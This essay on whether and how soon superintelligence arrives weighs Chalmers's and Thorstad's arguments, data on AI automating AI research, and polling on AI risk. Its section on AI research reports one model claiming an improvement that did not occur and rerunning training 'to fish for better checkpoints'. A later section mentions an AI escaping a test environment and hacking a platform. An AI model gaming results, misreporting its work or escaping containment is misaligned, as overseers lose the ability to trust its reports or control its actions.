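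He also argues, without relying on Lindy's law, that companies have little reason to gamble on a new paradigm while larger LLMs keep getting better. If LLMs stopped improving, he thinks companies would spend a few confused months trying alternatives that researchers had already proposed, until one worked. Progress would then continue from where LLMs had stopped, so forecasters could keep extending the present trend.

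This assumes that a good alternative is already available. Byrnes thinks researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for the brain's algorithm without finding it. It also assumes that the money would keep coming, but funding has collapsed before when progress disappointed investors or governments. Mitchell describes two of these "AI winters", one in the 1970s and another from the late 1980s. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Companies have now borrowed heavily to build data centres for LLMs, so a third winter could be severe.

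Some people therefore draw the opposite conclusion from Alexander's. One reader told Byrnes that the success of LLMs was the only reason anyone expected superintelligence so soon. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without working out how it learns, the reader argued, so if progress in LLMs stalls, there is no reason to expect something much better in the next five or ten years, and everyone can relax.

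Another reader replied that computing power has become cheap enough to change this. He estimated that doing as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 by 2030. Many more researchers could then afford to test new designs at that scale. But he didn't think such reasons alone justified a probability above about 25 percent for the next ten years.

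That seems about right to me. Someone who became certain that LLMs were a dead end would lose the best evidence for superintelligence arriving early. But the chips, data centres and thousands of trained researchers would still exist, and earlier paradigms left nothing like them behind when they failed. The yearly chance of a breakthrough would probably fall as investment slowed, which Demski expects after about 2030, but not to its 1990 level.

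LLMs might also help researchers find the kind of AI that replaces LLMs. In 2025, Byrnes expected them to help only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. That is harder to believe now that an LLM has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was his example of a problem whose solution might be simple but still take people a very long time to find. However, a new learning algorithm is harder to check than a proof, because researchers have to train a system with it and see what the system can do.

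## From human level to far beyond it

If LLMs or their successors reach human level, they will still be far short of superintelligence. An AI as good as an average office worker at everything would transform the economy without being superintelligent. Chalmers argued from human-level AI to superintelligence using two premises. The extension premise is that soon after human-level AI exists, there will be AI more intelligent than any human. The amplification premise is that superintelligence will follow soon after that. By "soon after" he meant within decades, though he thought "within years" would also be reasonable.

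### Whether the first human-level AI can be improved

Chalmers expected human-level AI to go out of date soon after people make it, as computer products do. His argument requires that people create it by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to make more intelligent systems.

Some methods of creating human-level intelligence aren't extendible. Chalmers pointed out that people already do it by having children, and that getting better at conceiving them wouldn't make the children geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more accurate emulation of a person is a closer copy but no more intelligent. Engineers could run emulations faster, modify them, or use them to study how thinking works, but any gain in intelligence would have to come from that extra work. A system that learns is more promising, because researchers can improve its learning algorithm or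 give it more to learn from. Chalmers thought this would probably take it past human level.

The likelihood of the extension premise depends on how human-level AI is reached. Suppose that in 2010 a woman gave the premise a 90 percent chance if human-level AI came from machine learning and a 50 percent chance if it came from brain emulation. She thought the two routes equally likely, so she was 70 percent confident overall. In 2026 all the leading systems learn from data, and nobody is close to emulating a human brain. If she now thinks machine learning is 95 percent likely to reach human level first, her confidence should rise to 88 percent. Her numbers are invented, but today's systems do support the premise in this way, and would even if they were much less capable.

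LLMs fit the argument less neatly than Chalmers's example of a learning system, because their pre-training partly resembles emulation. It trains a model to predict what people wrote, so a model that did this perfectly would imitate human writers perfectly. The model still isn't strictly limited to human ability, because text also records facts about the world. Predicting an experiment's results from a description of its design, for example, might require more knowledge of physics than the designer had. But the supply of human text is finite, and little of it shows reasoning far better than that of the best humans.

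Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is easier to extend, because it doesn't need human examples to copy. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published figures that help to separate the two stages. They concern pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, lists the losses of four OpenAI models next to their scores on a general index of capabilities:

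| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 predict text about as well as GPT-4o but are much more capable, because OpenAI gave them far more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores lower than o1 and o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130, though they predict text almost equally well.

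Developers found a large improvement that didn't depend on better imitation, which is fairly strong evidence that they can extend the present method. It is weaker evidence that they can extend it to every skill. More reinforcement learning might take AI far past humans in mathematics while hardly improving its ability to manage a team.

Uneven progress also supports the extension premise. An AI reaches human level only when its weakest important skills do, so the first human-level AI will already be far better than humans in many fields. But the skills that still need to improve will be those that developers found hardest to train, so the last stretch to superintelligence could be the slowest.

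### Whether better AI designs better AI

The amplification premise comes from Good's argument about machines that design better machines. Chalmers imagined a chain in which each AI creates a successor that is significantly more intelligent than itself. His argument that the chain would reach superintelligence depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold until the chain reaches superintelligence. If superintelligence meant 100 times human intelligence and each generation were 10 percent more intelligent than the last, that would take 49 generations.

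Nobody knows how to measure intelligence in percentages like these, but they show how much depends on whether the gains shrink:

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 2.6 times | 117 times | none |
| 10%, 9%, 8.1%, … | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |

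The last row is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns. In the middle row, the decline is mild, with each gain nine-tenths as large as the one before, yet the process never reaches three times the starting level.

Faster generations don't solve this problem. Suppose the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. In theory, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. If each brought a 10 percent gain, intelligence would grow without bound within that time, at least until it reached physical limits. But if the gains halved each time, the machine would never get past the limit in the last row of the table. It would still become much faster, and Chalmers thought a small gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would together have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

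Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he suspected that the gains would grow instead. As an example, he suggested that the mathematician Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) found two faults with this example. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it is weak evidence about what happens after many rounds of improvement. Second, it equates intelligence with skill at design, though some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right, so the example gives the proportionality thesis little support.

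### Thorstad's reasons to expect slower growth

Thorstad's target is the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may get close to human intelligence. He gives five reasons to doubt the rest:

1. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find.
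3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
4. Physical limits and scarce resources get in the way.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Some people expect extraordinary growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad compares such models to a famous forecast from 1960, which extrapolated the growth of the world's population to infinity by 2026, although that growth later slowed.

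But superintelligence doesn't require growth this fast. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Although he considers that too slow for an intelligence explosion, it would produce superintelligence within about twenty years of human-level AI.

His evidence that ideas get harder to find is strong. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen.

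Chips still kept improving in those years, because companies spent far more on research. AI could increase research effort in a new way, since a company with one AI that is good at research can run thousands of copies of it. Thorstad replies that ideas will be just as hard to find whoever is looking for them. That is true, so the outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

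Suppose it takes a year to double the ability of AI researchers, and each doubling also doubles the amount of research they can do in a month. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next one will take nine months and the one after that less than seven. If each needs three times as much, the next will take 18 months and the one after that 27. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up in the first and slows down in the second. Nobody has measured how fast the difficulty grows well enough to know which case is closer to the truth.

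Thorstad illustrates bottlenecks with an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work becomes much faster and the rest doesn't change. The whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster, however fast that nine-tenths gets. Similarly, if running experiments takes half of the time in AI research and AI can't shorten them, AI could at most double the pace of research, even if it did everything else instantly. This counts heavily against an intelligence explosion within days, but less against rapid progress over several years, because companies would have time to build more data centres or find ways of learning more from each experiment.

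Physical limits are easiest to see in chips, where the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Algorithms might have more room for improvement, though Thorstad warns that researchers have studied some for so long that these may already be close to the best possible. The matrix results of 2026 show that either can be true, since OpenAI's AI found a much faster method and then proved that this method was the best possible.

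The remaining reason is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad finds hard to believe.

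However, whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are designed so that a 400-point advantage means odds of about ten to one. If a program's rating rises steadily by 400 points every few years, its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by ten each time. Chalmers made the related point that switching to a logarithmic measure turns exponential growth into linear growth.

Thorstad challenged defenders of rapid growth to find a plausible measure of performance that had risen exponentially. METR's time horizon, which Kinniment and colleagues found to be doubling every few months, is now a good candidate. But nobody knows how many doublings it would take to get from today's AI to superintelligence, so the time horizon doesn't show that intelligence is growing exponentially.

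Together, Thorstad's reasons make it unlikely that AI will go from human level to superintelligence within weeks. They count much less against the claim that someone will eventually build superintelligence. He concedes that falling research productivity may not prevent a modest advance beyond current knowledge, and people could keep improving AI even if it never contributed much to its own design.

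### If intelligence is not one quantity

All of this treats intelligence as a single quantity that can go up or down, like temperature. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kelly (2017) argues that a mind is instead a bundle of different abilities. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would rank squirrels above people in intelligence. Kelly expects every design to involve trade-offs, so a machine built to do everything would do nothing especially well. He points out that after 200 years of industrial machinery, no single machine can outperform an average person at every physical task.

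Kelly's comparison partly undermines his argument. He accepts that machines *as a group* surpass people at running, lifting and precise cutting. Similarly, a collection of specialised AI systems that far exceeded humans at nearly all cognitive work would be superintelligent for most purposes. It would also be easier to coordinate than a racing car and a crane, because software can instantly pass a task from one system to another.

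Chalmers had already restated his argument so that it required only one ability that amplifies itself, rather than a single quantity called intelligence. Systems with more of such an ability are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. Programming might be one example. If people can build a machine that programs better than they do, and better programmers in turn build machines that program better still, then programming ability will rise far above the human level.

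Other abilities will rise too if they are correlated with the first. The correlation can be loose, as long as a large enough improvement in programming always brings some improvement in, say, scientific reasoning. It can also be indirect. Chalmers doubted that a brilliant designer would be especially happy, but thought it more plausible that such a designer could create happy systems. Similarly, an AI good only at inventing learning algorithms might build another AI that is good at chemistry.

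The restated argument answers Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, since people can compare programs, proofs and scientific predictions one at a time. It doesn't settle whether all the important abilities are correlated, which Chalmers called a substantive open question. Superintelligence requires nearly all of these abilities, so an AI that became extremely good at programming but improved little at judging people would satisfy the argument without being superintelligent.

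Kelly also attacks what he calls "thinkism", the belief that a lack of intelligence is all that holds progress back. Cells take days or years to respond to a treatment, and physicists can't learn what happens inside a particle collision without building a collider. This objection applies more to what a superintelligence could achieve than to whether one could exist. A machine that designed far better experiments than any human biologist would still count as superintelligent in biology, even if the cells took just as long to grow.

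This problem affects AI research less than biology. Its experiments are mostly training runs, which companies can often shorten or multiply by using more chips. So AI could get much better at AI research while medicine, for example, improved only as fast as clinical trials allowed.

### How much AI research AI already does

Chalmers noted that the chain of improvements could start with a system well below human level, if that system could design a better one. People can therefore start testing the amplification premise now, by looking at how much AI contributes to AI research.

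On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate of OpenAI's agents doubled to 46 percent between March and October 2026. OpenAI also reports a rise from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the increase may have come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

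If agents did 46 percent of all the work in AI research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go about 1.85 times as fast. The real gain is probably smaller, because researchers have to check the agents' work and redo what they get wrong. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. Even so, when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff. That implies they thought 60 people with agents could do about as much as 100 without.

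These figures are good evidence that AI can take over a growing part of the work of making AI, but weak evidence for the proportionality thesis, because completing twice as many tasks doesn't mean making models twice as good. OpenAI said in September that overall progress probably wouldn't grow as fast as its measures of activity, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

Designing better AI also takes good ideas, and most of those still come from people. According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on pre-training GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said Codex had found key insights, and another said their own idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. The researchers responsible for later stages of training still credited people with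 every idea they named. These are recollections from one company, but they suggest that AI was just beginning to contribute ideas to its own development in late 2026.

Epoch AI tested this ability directly by giving two models 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips and asking them to invent a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

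GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement. On a more generous assessment the figure would be 35 percent, but its technique also made training much slower. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, though the model claimed it had. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

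Such behaviour would be a serious problem in a chain of AI systems that each design the next. If each system exaggerated its successor's abilities, people or other reliable systems would have to check every step, and that checking could become a bottleneck.

The test may make AI look further behind human researchers than it is, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had succeeded, and most researchers with 3,000 hours of computing time would probably not invent anything as good. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen that method in their training data and still did worse than the original paper, so carrying out ideas was also difficult for them. This is fairly strong evidence that AI could not run the whole chain by itself in late 2026. It is much weaker evidence about 2030, and Owen and Bye add that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have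 done.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a smaller study from AI as Normal Technology, reached a similar conclusion. In two cases, agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In AI research, as in their other work in 2026, models were better at tasks with a checkable answer than at deciding what was worth doing.

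The best evidence for amplification comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributed most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of improvement to the company's own AI. This is an estimate of how much faster the models themselves are improving, which is what the premise is about, unlike OpenAI's success rates. But METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. A single doubling also can't show whether the next gain will be larger or smaller. Finding out would require measuring several generations of AI and comparing how much each improved with how much it helped improve the next.

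The amplification premise also makes an exception if people choose not to continue. Kaplan wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI, unless humans oversee it. OpenAI said its reports don't mean it intends to pursue self-improvement in full. If companies keep to such limits, the chain could proceed slowly or stop even though the technology would allow more.

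Kaplan's view that algorithms have dominated recent progress supports the amplification premise. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If ideas matter that much, AI that produces ideas could speed up progress without larger training runs. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, made this argument, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

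Some new algorithms also work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms would then come from having more chips, and AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would progress more slowly than one would predict from past progress. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, because he guesses that companies measure their algorithms every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. He wants AI companies to publish the data so that others can check.

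## How to weigh the evidence in public debate about risk

People who warn the public about superintelligence can start with what AI systems already do, or with the general arguments based on brains and continued progress. The choice affects whom they convince and how convincing their case remains when a new model disappoints people or technology shares fall.

### Two ways to make the case

Current systems are concrete, which helps answer the charge that superintelligence is science fiction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

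Before the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of how OpenAI's AI had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Future risks they might have dismissed as fearmongering now seemed plausible. The script also changed in other ways between the rounds, so the story may not be the only reason for the different reaction.

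When a speaker presents current systems such as ChatGPT as the reason to expect superintelligence, a disappointing next release looks like a reason to stop expecting it.

The general arguments don't have this weakness, because they rest on facts that new products don't change, such as the existence of brains. But Newport complains that they skip the engineering. He says that advocates, when pressed, nearly always answer that an AI slightly smarter than people will build a smarter one, and so on. He calls this a rhetorical sleight of hand, since nobody knew how to make an AI that could build cutting-edge systems on its own. That was a fair description in 2025, but it is less so now that METR has found that Anthropic's AI is speeding up the company's research, although AI still can't do such research without people.

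The safety researcher who replied to Newport also addressed his comparison to a talk about fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. He asked readers to imagine that tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning one, that optimists expected success in 5 years and sceptics in 15, and that some founders of the field thought it might cause human extinction. In that world, he wrote, people should certainly be giving talks about fences. This is a good reply, but it depends on facts about the AI industry. The general arguments show that superintelligence is worth discussing at some point, but to explain why people should discuss it now, a speaker has to talk about current AI.

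Yudkowsky and Soares use both approaches. Their warning is about superintelligence, and they discuss LLMs partly because LLMs are what currently works. In their online answer for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that they aren't sure LLMs are the shortest path to superintelligence, and that studying LLMs shows how little anyone understands about the minds that companies are growing. They also cite an obstacle that researchers have overcome. People used to say LLMs could not carry out long chains of reasoning, and now LLMs do so routinely.

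A stalled model would not refute this position, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect researchers to fix the problem or find another method. That also makes the position hard to test, which was Christiano's complaint about Byrnes. The best way around this difficulty is to support each claim with its own evidence. If a model then disappoints people, a speaker who has used brains as evidence that superintelligence is possible can revise the predicted date without changing the rest of the case.

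### What GPT-5 was evidence of

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation, and within days more than 4,000 people had signed a petition to get an older model back. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* described GPT-5 as better than earlier models at some things and worse at others, and asked whether AI might stay at roughly its current level for a while. Fortune (2025) quotes an AI researcher who asked, "What about the promised AGI?" Bloomberg Government published an opinion piece titled *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*.

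Some of this reaction was about OpenAI rather than AI in general. Marcus reports that on the night of the launch, the betting odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of the month fell from 75 to 14 percent within an hour. The bet was on which company would lead, so if OpenAI fell behind because a rival's model was better, the drop could be a sign that AI was progressing quickly.

Other complaints were about the launch itself. In *GPT-5*, Zvi lists usage limits, missing features, and a faulty system for choosing which version of the model answered each question. Many people therefore judged GPT-5 by its fastest and weakest version. They also compared it with GPT-4 from memory, overlooking the large improvements OpenAI had already released under other names.

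Marcus treated GPT-5 as the central test of whether making models bigger would lead to AGI, and said that it had failed. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than the model before it. New methods for the later stages of training had let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model, partly because competitors left it little time to try them on a larger one. So GPT-5 was a poor test of whether bigger models are better.

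GPT-4.5 was a better test, and it gives the sceptics some support. Epoch AI thinks it was probably also an attempt at "GPT-5". It was much larger than its predecessors, but OpenAI decided it did not deserve the name. Newport was therefore largely right that developers were getting less from pre-training and had turned to other methods, but he wrongly expected those methods to produce only small gains.

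Time horizons offer a way to check whether progress had slowed. In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The second increase was smaller, but Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out that GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, while GPT-4 had come 34 months after GPT-3. The 36-fold increase amounts to one doubling every 6.6 months and the 25-fold increase to one every 6.2 months, so progress had become slightly faster on this measure.

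Suppose that in July 2025 a careful observer gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2035. He thought GPT-5 was 40 percent likely to disappoint if human-level AI would arrive by then, and 60 percent likely if it wouldn't. When GPT-5 disappointed, he should have lowered his estimate to 40 percent. Once he learned that OpenAI had used a smaller training run and botched the launch, he should have realized that the disappointment was almost equally likely either way and raised his estimate most of the way back to 50 percent. Many people seem to have lowered their estimates without raising them again.

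The misreading also reached politics. An AI policy specialist in Washington, quoted by Zvi, said people who barely used AI kept asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. The *Financial Times* cited analysts who said Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to making sure that American chips and models dominated the world. Zvi replies that the government had chosen that priority months earlier, so GPT-5 was at most another argument for it.

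GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. By November 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, on harder tasks. The people who announced a stall in 2025 were wrong about the next fifteen months. They could still be right that LLMs will level off before superintelligence, because one disappointing launch was weak evidence about that either way.

### Falling shares and advertisements

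The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 is a second, unusually clear test, because AI capabilities improved as prices fell. The chip index lost a quarter of its value over October and November. In the same two months, OpenAI's AI found a faster way to multiply matrices, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

AI could become far more capable while profits disappointed investors, if several companies sold equally good models and competition drove down prices. Disappointing profits have no bearing on whether superintelligence is possible. They are some evidence against it coming soon, because developers need investors' money to keep expanding, but they are weaker than direct evidence that models have stopped improving.

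People who treated rising share prices as a sign that superintelligence was near can't ignore the fall. A milder version of this criticism applies to Zvi. In the same post, he called the stock market badly informed because investors panicked in January 2025 over a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and smart because they shrugged off GPT-5. He may have been right both times, but someone who trusts the market only when it agrees with him can't learn anything from it.

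People also often judge AI's prospects by what AI companies sell. In autumn 2025, OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos. Newport argued in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* that a company that still expected its technology to run large parts of the economy soon "wouldn't be seeking to make a quick buck selling ads" against fake videos. He concluded that OpenAI had realised its invention was less powerful than it had hoped.

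This inference works only if the ads show that OpenAI's leaders don't expect superintelligence soon and if the leaders' expectations are a good guide to the truth. Both assumptions are weak. A company that expected superintelligence within five years would still need money to build it, and investors would want to see revenue in the meantime. It might also want a business to fall back on if it was wrong. Altman said that OpenAI could have made another giant model but lacked the chips to serve it to everyone who would want it.

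A company's decision to sell ads is weak evidence about whether superintelligence is near, because ads are a weak sign of what its leaders expect, and their expectations are a weak sign of what will happen. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a company has a 60 percent chance of selling ads if its leaders expect superintelligence soon, and a 90 percent chance if they don't. Suppose also that the leaders have an 80 percent chance of expecting it if it is coming soon, and a 50 percent chance if it isn't. Ads are then 66 percent likely if superintelligence is near and 75 percent likely if it isn't. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that superintelligence is near should lower that to about 47 percent on learning that the company sells ads.

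In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that an OpenAI executive told staff to pause all "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users. Anyone who counted the launch of Sora as evidence against superintelligence should count its closure as evidence in favour. But the closure has an ordinary explanation, since AI video is expensive to produce, as Newport had pointed out. OpenAI was also still testing ads in ChatGPT. Neither the launch nor the closure of Sora is much evidence of how close superintelligence is.

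### Which arguments persuade people

Researchers have measured in several ways whether arguments about AI risk change people's minds. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 Americans estimated how likely advanced AI is to wipe out or disempower humanity, read one argument, and then estimated again. Their initial estimates averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11 percent. In the main round, 20 percent of participants raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

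A talk at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after Soares presented the case from his book and answered objections. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50 percent to 70 percent, but the average rose by only about six points. The median makes the change look bigger than it was because people chose from a few wide ranges, and 61 percent chose the same range both times.

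Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and the speaker had co-written the study. The result shows that a live event can change the views of people who are already interested, but it is weak evidence about the general public.

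Reading can also change opinions, though not always the ones a campaigner might expect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people excerpts from articles about the dangers of AI. Afterwards they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming, with the data about 147,000 times as probable if the reading had an effect as if it had none. The results were too weak to show whether the reading changed opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI. In the main experiment, with more than 700 other people, describing AI in human terms, such as "how they think", made little difference when the articles were neutral.

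Campaigners also want to know which messages work best. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs were the most compelling, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk were the least. The researchers suggest that existential risk did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike any they have experienced.

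This method only ranks the messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked of six themes could still persuade many people. The test also took place nine months before the Hugging Face incident, which gave campaigners a concrete example of AI escaping control. Engagious found that the most effective script started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the incident, and then moved on to future catastrophes.

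#### Persuasive and sound are different things

One of the eleven arguments that AI Impacts tested was a decoy. The researchers introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It did badly at raising their estimates of the risk, so people were not responding entirely at random. Still, since they rated an irrelevant argument so highly, a high rating is poor evidence that an argument is good.

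The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates of the chance of extinction, but that doesn't make it a bad argument. A reader of the study pointed out that the argument mentioned experts who put the chance at 5 percent, well below what many participants had already said. Someone who starts at 24 percent and learns that experts say 5 percent has good reason to lower their estimate, so people may have been responding to the argument sensibly.

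*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. This may be because the arguments convince people who study them, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study them. The survey can't separate these explanations, so neither side should use it to claim that informed people agree with them.

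The success of messages about jobs and children raises a similar problem, because AI could put millions of people out of work or harm children without ever becoming superintelligent. A person who joins a campaign for those reasons may support a sensible law but has learned nothing about whether superintelligence is coming. That may not matter to a campaigner who only wants the law. In the first round of focus groups, Engagious found that people supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

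### What Americans say they want

Most Americans were wary of superintelligence well before the systems of 2026. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports a September 2023 poll of 1,118 Americans, in which 63 percent of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. A think tank that works on AI policy commissioned the poll. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports a study in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

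Poll results on AI depend on which policies the question offers. In mid-September 2026, Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48 percent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31 percent wanted it to continue. A few days later, YouGov polled 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most preferred to slow it down, and most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. A pause, a slowdown and a permanent stop are different policies, and a campaigner who quotes only one of these polls can make the public sound much more radical or relaxed than it is.

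An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, fits the preference for slowing down. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 percent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, while 27 percent thought the speed was about right and 8 percent too slow. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

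In the Politico poll, 17 percent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and another 46 percent called the risk significant or moderate. These answers are weak evidence about the risk itself, since most respondents have no special knowledge of AI. They matter more for the claim that someone will build superintelligence, because Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a decision not to build it. Public support for slowing AI makes that decision somewhat more likely in the United States, but it has little effect on a race with other countries.

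### Laws that depend on the route

A law against superintelligence must define what it forbids, which requires some view of how superintelligence will come about. Byrnes, who expects it to come from a new paradigm rather than from LLMs, worries that campaigners have chosen the wrong target. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that public advocacy focuses so heavily on LLMs that researchers trying to replace them can present themselves as allies who also dislike LLMs. He says nearly everyone he can think of who does this work already describes it in terms that sound like safety, such as "robust" or "controllable". He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken.

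Byrnes is also pessimistic about regulation. Only a few companies have data centres large enough to train the best LLMs, and many proposals rely on governments being able to find and inspect them. Byrnes guesses that someone could train his kind of AI on a single gaming graphics card. If so, tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it, and monitoring large data centres would help only slightly.

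If he is wrong about the technology, most of this worry disappears. The systems of 2026 make it more likely than it was in 2025 that superintelligence will come from LLMs, and therefore that inspecting data centres would work. But campaigners would lose almost nothing by saying "superintelligence" when that is what they mean, and it would protect them if he turns out to be right. Changing the laws would be harder, because inspectors who can count chips have no way to look for an algorithm that nobody has invented.

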